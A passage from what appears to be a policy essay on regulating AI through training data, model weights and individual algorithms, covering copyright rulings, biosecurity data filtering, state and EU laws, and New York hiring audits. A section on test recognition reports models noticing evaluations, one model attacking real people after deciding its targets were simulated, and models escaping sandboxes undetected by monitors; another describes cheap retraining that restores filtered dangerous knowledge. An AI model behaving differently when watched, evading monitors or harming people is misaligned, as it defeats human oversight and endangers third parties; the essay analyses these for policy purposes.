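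Under that ruling, the cheapest way to comply is to buy a copy of each book. This deals with piracy but does little for authors who worry mainly about competition from the model. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same month, another judge in California ruled for Meta but warned that such copying would often be illegal. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that both decisions depended on their facts.

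The first American appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the developer. Ross Intelligence had trained a legal search tool on material from Westlaw, a rival service. On 29 September 2026 the court held that copyright protected 2,243 of Westlaw's case summaries and that Ross had not made fair use of them. Brinsa (2026) observes in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* that the judges were most interested in what the model was for.

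The ruling's reach is uncertain. Mills reads it as excluding fair use wherever a market for licensing the material exists or is emerging. But Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed this was not a generative AI case, so courts hearing the pending lawsuits could still reject Mills's broader reading.

Copyright law therefore applies only partly at the data stage. Anthropic's pirated library was unlawful however the company used it, but the case against Ross depended on the product it was building. Lawsuits are also slow. Ross closed in 2021, citing the cost of being sued, and lost the appeal five years later.

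A licensing system could pay authors without a lawsuit. Curl and Rozenshtein describe a proposal for "extended collective licensing", which would let developers legally train on copyrighted works while compensating the rights holders. A developer could then deal with a few collecting bodies instead of millions of authors, although someone would still have to decide how to divide the money.

### Filtering out dangerous biology

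Dangerous knowledge is harder to regulate through data because the harm occurs only if somebody uses the model to cause it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a developer could prevent a model from acquiring such knowledge. They listed key terms from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats, then searched their training data for documents containing at least two of the terms.

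Their stronger filter removed every match, which took out 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final phase. In a weaker version, a small AI classifier reviewed the matches from the final phase and kept many of them, so the filter removed only 4.96 per cent of that phase's documents. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the compute used in training.

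O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered and unfiltered data. The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on questions about biological threats when they had to judge each possible answer separately. They showed no loss outside biology on tests of general knowledge and reasoning. The threat questions covered fairly harmless facts related to dangerous ones, so the results don't show how much a filter would hinder a real attacker.

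A filter can also remove individual words and phrases. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this on medical knowledge, a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the model did about as well as an unfiltered one trained with 1/30 of the compute. Removing words and phrases slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology but had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

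Filtering seems to work better for keeping facts out of a model than for preventing tendencies such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues point to other experiments in which removing toxic text did not reliably make models safer, and they suspect the reason is that a model can be toxic without precise knowledge. Bias may be similarly hard to filter out, because past prejudice can affect a whole set of hiring records and there may be no small group of documents to remove.

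### Putting the knowledge back

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, including on the material the developer left out. O'Brien and colleagues tried this on filtered models, using 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid safeguards added after the original training.

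However, a run of ten thousand steps costs only about $50 in computing time, according to an estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). The attacker also needs suitable text, which may be a bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that creating the dataset they used, similar datasets and the accompanying tests cost more than $200,000.

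For some biological models, the data is already public. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models, which learn patterns in protein sequences, with and without viral proteins. The models trained without viral proteins were worse at predicting them and performed almost the same on others. But further training on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model. That training took at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a 400,000th of the EU's compute threshold and far below any other existing threshold.

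The filter's effects also varied by virus family. In tests of how mutations affect a virus, the largest model did much worse on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but hardly any worse on the family that includes influenza. A regulator who looked only at the average score would have missed this difference.

Developers may be able to make retraining harder. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical text from the training data and also trained the model to predict such text badly. Restoring the lost ability then took more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the $50 attack, it would cost about $1,000, which almost anyone with the skill to carry it out could still afford.

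An attacker may be able to supply the missing information with a question instead of retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well because they could still use the information in the abstracts. A safeguard added after training blocked many of these answers, but none of the defences withstood retraining combined with supplied information. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find the information with a search engine, a person can too, so the model may add little.

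### Restricting the most hazardous datasets

Since retraining is cheap for anyone who has the right data, some researchers want to restrict access to the data itself. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five "Biosecurity Data Levels":

| Level | What the data could help a model learn | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below | Open |
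| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed and logged |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics move between species or escape detection | Accredited users |
| 3 | How human viruses spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval for each use |
| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than natural strains | Screening in advance |

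The vast majority of biological data would be at level 0. At the top two levels, researchers would send their code to a secure computing centre and receive only results that have been checked, as some health researchers already do with patient records.

Bloomfield and colleagues propose that Congress create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. The rules would apply to privately funded scientists as well as those with government grants, and researchers could appeal decisions. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed this kind of framework. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), an article in Science, also calls for narrow restrictions that governments regularly reassess.

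It is unclear how narrow these controls can be. Jaime Yassif of NTI, an American security organisation, favours tiered access but says it is an open question whether controls on data about human pathogens would be enough. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that the most useful data links a virus's genes to its behaviour. They acknowledge that some models already predict how well viruses will do from genetic sequences alone, and that the levels they propose would need revising if this became common. But Maiwald and colleagues found that removing some viral families from the training data had little effect on what a model learned about the rest, which suggests that controls on a few families could work.

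The blog post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the worry that such controls could slow the response to an emergency. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. But officials may not recognise an outbreak as significant in its first weeks, when scientists most need the data.

The proposal covers only newly created data, so it would not have stopped Maiwald and colleagues from retraining their models with public sequences. Its main value would be keeping future, more detailed datasets from spreading in the same way.

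### Who to supervise and what to check

Training data comes from too many sources for a regulator to supervise them all. A rule on general training data should therefore usually put the duty on the developer, who has all the material in one place. The most hazardous biological datasets are an exception. They take money and expertise to produce, so a regulator could probably list the laboratories that make them.

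A short list of laboratories would not prevent leaks, because one person can copy a dataset and share it with thousands of others. Hidden markers could help trace a leak, but Bloomfield and colleagues say markers that survive editing are still difficult to make. Developers can also get data from countries with weaker rules, either through brokers or by scraping it. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their system can work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts something similar.

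American rules on data may also face constitutional challenges. Curl and Rozenshtein cite a 2011 Supreme Court decision, *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, which treated creating and sharing information as speech.

Checking a developer's data before training is quite practical. O'Brien and colleagues filtered roughly 550 billion tokens in a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, which would cost about $6,000 at $2 per chip-hour. At that rate, filtering 15 trillion tokens would cost an inspector about $160,000, a small fraction of the cost of training a leading model.

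Checking whether developers filtered their data is much harder after training, because inspectors can't recover a list of training documents from a model's weights. A filtering rule would therefore need to make developers keep their training data, or at least give inspectors access to it before the training run. Inspectors could also test the finished model, since one that answers virology questions well was probably trained on virology material. Public statements are a poor substitute for either check. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers said they filtered harmful material, but none explained precisely what they had removed or how well the filtering had worked.

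### The comparison with lead

Filtering training data is much like taking lead out of petrol, in that a small number of firms remove something harmful before the product reaches millions of users. But few drivers had any reason to put the lead back, whereas someone who wants a weapon has a strong reason to restore what a developer removed, and may be able to do so for less than $100.

Cutting the lead in petrol by 90 per cent also cut the lead from exhausts by about 90 per cent. A filter that removes 90 per cent of the dangerous material from training data might prevent much less than 90 per cent of the learning, because a model can learn a lot from a few examples. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from short quotations in English documents. In their own experiments, however, even an inaccurate filter worked well when they set it to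 remove more text, though it also removed more harmless material.

Refiners could also replace lead with other sources of octane, but a vaccine researcher has no substitute for virology. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reduce this loss in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They trained models with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised type of computer code. Switching off a module left a model much like one trained on filtered data, so a developer could keep the virology module on for vetted researchers and switch it off for everyone else.

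With the virology module off, the models resisted a small amount of retraining about as well as models trained on filtered data, though Roland and colleagues expect a determined attacker to recover some of the virology ability. The developer would also have to keep the complete model secure, because anyone with a copy could switch the module back on.

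## Rules on models and their weights

Developers use data and compute to produce a set of weights, and a law can put duties on the company that holds them. Few companies train the strongest models, so regulators would not have many to supervise. A correction to a model also reaches everyone who uses it afterwards.

Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of a model that people can trick into revealing its training data. Every application built on that model can inherit the flaw. Suppose fixing the model costs its developer $2 million, while adding a filter costs $20,000 per application (both figures are invented). Fixing the model is cheaper once more than 100 applications depend on it.

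Some critics object to this reach. An article in Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, contrasts AI with pork. Farmers can build special pens to meet California's rules, but training a second frontier model for one state would be a billion-dollar undertaking, so a state that changes how developers train their models changes those models for the whole country. This is a fair worry about laws that dictate training, but the state laws passed so far mostly require developers to publish and report information. Developers can also vary some safeguards, such as filters on users' requests, from place to place.

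### What developers must do

The EU's AI Act puts documentation duties on the providers of all general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", mostly those above the Act's compute threshold. Their providers must evaluate the model, reduce the risks they find, protect it against theft and attack, and report serious incidents. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model qualifying, though they can argue when they do that the model is not risky (*AI Act for the Working Programmer*, 2024). The rules became enforceable in August 2026, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

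Most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice, which names four risks that providers must always consider: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over the model. Under the text reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a provider that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Europe has no official technical standard for these models yet, so the detailed rules bind only the companies that signed.

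California's SB 53 leaves more to the developer. Each large developer must write, publish and follow its own safety framework. The framework must address "catastrophic risk", which The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* summarises as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion of damage.

| Duty | EU, for models with systemic risk | California, for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing risk | Begins during development and continues after release | Developer publishes a summary by the time of release |
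| Internal use | Mostly outside the Act if the model never reaches the market | Framework must cover it, with regular summaries to the state |
| Securing weights | Adequate protection for the model and the hardware that holds it | Developer describes and follows its own measures for unreleased weights |
| Serious incidents | Report without undue delay | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

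The EU and California laws differ most on models that a company keeps to itself. The EU duties apply when a provider places a model on the market. Offering access over the internet is enough, as CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains, and the provider must then consider risks from developing the model as well as from its use. But a model that a company uses only for its own work is mostly outside the Act. California's law covers risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight. It is therefore better suited to incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which involved an unreleased model.

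A duty on internal use is also feasible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review the company carries out before using a new model internally. Neither the EU nor California requires developers to get government approval before using a model internally or releasing it. For weapons and cyberattacks, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) observes that governments have mostly enforced transparency and have not prescribed particular technical measures.

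New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026 that is much closer to California's law, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. The act takes effect in January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, rather than the 15 days California allows. Unlike California's law, it does not address protections for employees who report dangers, as Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* points out.

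Illinois became the third state to pass such a law when its governor signed a bill in July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Unlike the other two laws, it requires an annual independent audit of large developers (KPMG compares the three). The auditor reviews whether a developer is complying with its own policies (Fortune, 2026), so a developer with weak policies could pass every year. The developer also has to find the auditor, which seems worryingly similar to the old audit system in Gujarat.

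The American fines are small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is less than 1 per cent of the cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. EU fines for these duties can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue. Bad publicity and whistleblowers may do more than the fines to keep American developers honest.

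Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend the general design of SB 53. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them choose their safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies a way to check it. Ziosi and colleagues see the law partly as a way to collect evidence for later policy, and they think California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must make sure it learns enough about serious incidents. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

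That seems right, because a regulator that does not yet know what good practice looks like can learn a lot from comparing several companies' frameworks. But so far the approach involves much more trust than verification, and publishing a framework does not by itself make a model safer.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that only the EU and South Korea place binding, economy-wide duties on model providers to assess risk. Kenya, Chile, Brazil and Nigeria had considered bills with similar duties but not enacted them. The future of the three US state laws is uncertain. A presidential order of December 2025 aims to limit state regulation of AI, and KPMG says it is not yet clear whether the administration will use the order to challenge these laws.

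### Theft and export of weights

The safeguards on a hosted model work only while the developer controls the weights. Someone who steals a copy can retrain it to remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot get the copy back. This is why both the EU and the states include security in their rules, even though a catastrophe involving a stolen model might happen long after the theft.

California's incident rule is poorly suited to that delay. Developers must report a theft of weights only if it results in death, injury or harm that counts as a catastrophe. By then the thief could have passed the weights to anyone. The EU's code is better because its signatories agree to report a serious security breach, including stolen weights, within five days. A duty to report the theft itself would add very little work for developers, since they would presumably be investigating anyway.

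The United States also tried to control weights as exports. The January 2025 rule that set quotas for chips required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and close allies. The Trump administration announced that May that it was withdrawing the rule, days before companies would have had to comply.

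The rule exempted published weights. A developer might have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer, but could have published them for anyone to download without one. This seems absurd as a security measure, although American export law generally doesn't restrict published information. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open ones, sensibly, since foreign buyers could download something better. Its coverage would therefore have shrunk whenever the best open model improved.

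Export law can still affect models that run on a company's own servers. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites a Nextgov report that Anthropic suspended its top AI models in June 2026 after a US export-control order. Anthropic could do this because it held the weights.

### Open weights

A developer that has published its weights can't suspend the model. It can release a corrected version, but people who prefer the old one will keep it. The Montreal Protocol had a similar difficulty with the CFC-11 in old foam, although the foam, unlike the weights, eventually runs out of gas.

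A rule on open weights therefore has to take effect before publication or put the duty on someone other than the developer. Before publication, a regulator could require the developer to test the model as an attacker might use it, with the safeguards removed and some dangerous material added through retraining. It could also require the developer to offer the model through its own servers for a few months first, so that problems show up while the developer can still fix them. After publication, the duty could fall on the websites that host copies, the cloud companies that run them and the firms that build products on them, but none of these can reach a copy on a private computer.

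There are good reasons to accept some of this risk. Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model properly without the developer's permission. A hospital can run one on its own machines and keep patient records in the building. Small firms can adapt one without worrying that the supplier will raise its prices or withdraw it. It would also be dangerous for three or four companies to control every capable model. Strict duties before release would fall hardest on the universities and small developers that openness is meant to help.

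Supporters of openness often argue that a model should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to what people can already do with existing tools. This is the right comparison for a single release, but it works badly for a series of them. Suppose each new open model makes a certain kind of attack 5 per cent more likely to succeed than the last one. Each model looks harmless compared with its predecessor, yet after ten releases the chance of success has risen by 63 per cent. A regulator should therefore compare each new model with an older baseline as well as the latest one.

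The main argument for restricting the publication of model weights is that it can't be undone and leaves the developer unable to watch for misuse. This matters little for a model that writes marketing copy, but a single mistake could do great harm with a model that could help someone make a virus more dangerous. Safeguards built into the weights can't be relied on to prevent this, because removing them by retraining is cheap.

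A restriction also achieves less the sooner somebody else publishes an equally capable model. The UK's AI Security Institute tested two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on cyber tasks and found that they performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. It could be larger or smaller in other fields, such as biology.

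A few months can still be useful. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could fix flaws in their software before others had comparable tools. But the extra time helps only defenders who use it, not a hospital that updates its computers every three years. Both open-weight models AISI tested come from Chinese developers, so if American or European law stopped domestic developers from publishing comparable models, users could download the Chinese ones instead. This would be leakage, and the law might reduce openness at home without keeping the ability away from anyone.

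Current law's exemptions for open-weight models are narrower than the debate suggests. The EU excuses providers of these models from some documentation duties if the licence lets people use, modify and share the model, and the provider publishes the weights and information about the model's design and use. These providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so in principle the strongest open models face the same tests as closed ones.

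California has no general exemption for open weights either, but its security requirement covers only unreleased weights, since there is no point in securing what everyone already has. A developer can therefore end its duty to guard its weights by releasing them, which makes the assessment it does before release more important.

### Models that recognise tests

Nearly all of these duties rest on the assumption that a test before release shows how a model will behave afterwards, and that assumption is getting weaker. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when the institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 96 per cent of cases. Volkswagen's cars similarly had software that recognised when they were undergoing an emissions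 test.

The comparison isn't exact. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to cheat, whereas a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Noticing a test is also different from behaving differently because of it. But the possible effect on the results is large. Suppose a model behaves badly in a share *r* of real situations, recognises a share *s* of its tests, and always behaves well in the ones it recognises. The rate of bad behaviour that the tests find is

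$$m = r \times (1 - s)$$

If *r* is 5 per cent and *s* is 96 per cent, the tests find bad behaviour in only 0.2 per cent of cases. An evaluator who ran 1,000 tests would expect to see 2 failures instead of 50, and the model would pass under a law that set the limit at 1 per cent. This is the worst case, since a model that only considers that it might be in a test may not change its behaviour.

Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal workings to look for signs that the model thought it was being tested. In 43 per cent of the automated audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, those signs were connected to a concrete choice the model made, up from 32 per cent for an earlier model, Opus 5. The figures come from Anthropic's own report, as quoted by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of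 how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, it is hard to know how far to discount a good result.

The direction matters because a model that thinks nothing is real may behave worse. In July 2026, during one of the UK institute's cyber evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected with the exercise. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but weaker results. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it believes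 the setting is simulated.

So a regulator can reasonably add safeguards or delay a model's release if it misbehaves in a test, but good behavior in a test is much weaker grounds for relaxing the rules. This is a problem for compute thresholds that rely on tests to exempt harmless models from further duties. A law can still use tests for that purpose, but it should require other evidence too.

Monitoring, in which a second AI system watches what a model does in use, can provide other evidence, but it is getting harder as well. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 gives some of the institute's figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing down any reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved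 problems that would take a strong mathematics student about 40 minutes, while the limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning has nothing to check when the model solves problems this way.

In another experiment, researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach. The monitor could see the model's actions but not its reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64 per cent of the runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of them overall. The researchers had also switched off some of its protections, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. Monitoring still helps, but it can't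 yet make up for unreliable tests.

Independent checking would solve part of the problem. A developer that runs its own tests can tune a model to pass them or omit embarrassing results, while an evaluator it didn't choose has no reason to do either. Much of this checking is voluntary. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute, the first time it had bypassed that testing. The institute tested the next version before release. A law could require developers to give evaluators access, at least for the few developers with the strongest models.

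An independent test can still be unrealistic. The 96 per cent figure came from a government institute with no stake in the result. A drive on ordinary roads exposed Volkswagen, and the closest equivalent for AI is a random sample of what the model does in real use. An outside evaluator could examine that sample under strict privacy rules. Evaluators could also ask for access to the model's internal workings, to see whether it treats a situation as a test and how its behaviour changes when it does. Reporting incidents promptly would reveal some of what both methods miss. Most of this is unavailable for open-weight models, because nobody has a complete record of how people use them.

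### Risks that arise in the finished system

Even a perfect test of a model would miss some dangers. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the EU Act recognises systemic risk at the level of the model, but that the harm often comes from a finished system, which may escape proper oversight unless it falls into one of the Act's predefined high-risk categories. Carey also objects that the Act lets the companies that create systemic risk do much of the work of defining it.

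Suppose a model answers questions harmlessly in every test, and a company then connects it to a payment system, gives it a memory and lets it act without approval. Whether it can empty an account now depends on permissions set by the company, which the model's developer may not know. Models working together can also interact in unexpected ways. In the Hugging Face incident, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, which testing a single agent could not have shown. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) accepts that even extensive assessments can't anticipate every failure that emerges from new situations or from interactions between agents.

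The line between a model and a system is blurry. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed hundreds of academic papers and found no clear, consistent definition of either term, although the EU assigns different duties to models and systems. If a developer sells its weights with a filter that blocks dangerous requests, it is not obvious whether the filter is part of the model the developer must legally evaluate.

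The best reply to Carey is that each duty should fall on whoever has the control needed to carry it out. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* would give safety and transparency duties to those who design and train a model, and the duty to manage risks in a particular setting to those who adapt or deploy it. A hospital can limit what an AI system does on its wards, but it can't remove a dangerous ability from a model that runs on someone else's servers. Only the developer can do that, so nobody else could carry out the duty. Carey doesn't propose taking it away from developers, and says that regulation of these models remains essential.

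Ball and Ramakrishnan, in the earlier Carnegie Endowment paper, suggest instead regulating large developers as companies, as governments do with banks and insurers. Such a rule could cover a developer's security, internal experiments and all its products together, without anyone having to decide where a model ends. It would suit harms that start inside the developer, but it would not help much with the payment system, because a different company set that up.

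The reply that only the developer can fix a model is weaker for open weights, because anyone who downloads the model can alter their own copy. But a firm that repairs its copy doesn't fix the original that thousands of other people are running. Only the developer can change the model for all of them, and only before it publishes the weights.

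## Rules on individual algorithms

A rule on individual algorithms may require a firm to register each system, assess its risks, hire an auditor or get a licence, even if several systems use the same model. The attraction is that a test can closely resemble the real use. An auditor can try a hiring tool on job applications, whereas someone testing the model inside it has to guess what employers will ask it to do. Four existing or planned schemes divide the work quite differently:

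| Scheme | Who is responsible for filing | What someone checks | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, hiring tools | Employer, which posts the audit on its own website | Selection rates by sex and race | Auditor hired by the employer |
| China, public-facing algorithms | Company providing the service | The company's security self-assessment, with extra tests for large models | Internet regulator, before launch |
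| United States, AI medical devices | Manufacturer | Evidence that the device is safe and effective | Food and Drug Administration (FDA), usually before sale |
| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Provider of the system | Risk management, data, records and human oversight | Mostly the provider itself, with outside bodies for many products |

### Hiring audits in New York City

New York's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" needs an independent audit every year and must post a summary online. New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) also requires the employer to tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

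The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most-selected group}}$$

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, though this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 complies as long as it posts the ratio.

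In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues tested whether job seekers could find these audits. They drew 391 employers at random from a list made up mostly of firms that had recently hired Cornell graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites and their pages on two job sites, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers then checked what the students found.

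| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The sample leaned towards professional jobs. The students also never applied for any of the jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers emailed to applicants. Still, 5 per cent is a very low rate for audits that the law requires employers to publish.

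### Letting employers decide whether the law applies

The other 95 per cent did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Coverage therefore depends on how the employer uses the tool, which nobody outside the company can see.

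Suppose two companies buy the same program to score applicants. One bases 50 per cent of its decision on the score, 30 per cent on an interview and 20 per cent on a written test. It needs an audit because the score counts for more than any other factor. The other company gives the score and the interview 40 per cent each, so it can skip the audit even though the program may be just as biased.

Consumer Reports wrote to the employers on the researchers' behalf, and 26 replied. Twenty-three said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. That might count as a success for the law, though the people who replaced the tool could be biased too.

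Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance". An employer that has posted nothing may have no tool, consider its tool outside the law, be ignoring the law, or be withholding an unfavourable audit. An outsider can count the employers that comply but can't calculate a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many employers should have complied.

Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year for one continuing violation, and an audit showing a low ratio could be used in a much more expensive discrimination suit. Only 9 of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8. But in a companion study, auditors said that many tools fell below that threshold, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. The published results therefore probably make hiring software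 look fairer than it is.

### Weaknesses in the published audits

A larger collection looks less flattering. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours tracking down 116 audits, published in 44 reports by November 2024. They found audits for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, America's largest companies by revenue. Of the 116 audits, 53 per cent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. (A single audit contains many ratios, so this doesn't contradict the earlier finding.)

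Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and the audits leave them out. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, but another 50 applicants did not give their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, it advanced only 45 of 150 women, and the true ratio is 0.6. Under this kind of worst-case assumption, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70 per cent of the ratios they could check might be below 0.8. That fell to 28 per cent when they assumed the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest.

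The required measure also may not reflect how employers use a tool. For tools that give scores, auditors report the share of each group that scores above the median. A tool could put half the men and half the women above the median, for a perfect ratio of 1, even if nine of its ten highest scorers were men. An employer that interviewed only those ten would then interview almost no women.

Some audits used no data from real applicants. The law allows "test data" when there are too few real records, and one auditor generated the scores with a random-number function, so that audit couldn't reveal anything about the tool. Employers may also rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same software. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules largely let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. The employer chooses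 and pays that auditor, just as factories in Gujarat once chose and paid their pollution auditors.

### What the city's enforcement missed

New York's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had a formal workbook for these reviews but didn't use it, and it didn't consult the city's technology office, though it could have.

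All 32 companies had at least published something. The far larger group of employers that posted nothing would come to the department's attention mainly through complaints, and the complaint system barely worked. Three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that one caller was told to complain to the employer. (They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits.)

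The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full, including better reviews of audits, but declined to investigate why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Those refusals seem like a mistake, because applicants rarely know that software rejected them, so a lack of complaints is very weak evidence that employers are complying.

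Enforcement may be improving. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive department with more money and staff under a new commissioner, though its warning covers the department's work in general. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

Wright and colleagues would require an audit of any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer gave it. They would also put all the audits in one public repository. The audit requirement would close the biggest loophole, but vendors might respond by replacing scores with written summaries that have much the same effect, so a good definition would cover those too.

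### Filing algorithms in China

China leaves companies less room to decide for themselves. Its register began with the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms (Carnegie Endowment, 2022), and later rules extended it to generative AI. The register formally covers services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. According to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026), it covers all public-facing AI services in practice.

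In its filing, a company names the person responsible for the algorithm, describes the product, and completes a security self-assessment on a template for that type of algorithm. Companies answer more questions about bias and manipulation for recommendation systems, and more about misinformation and national security for generative systems. A company that doesn't file may be unable to launch its service, and some app stores refuse new apps without a registration number. This makes the law much harder to ignore quietly than New York's law is for employers.

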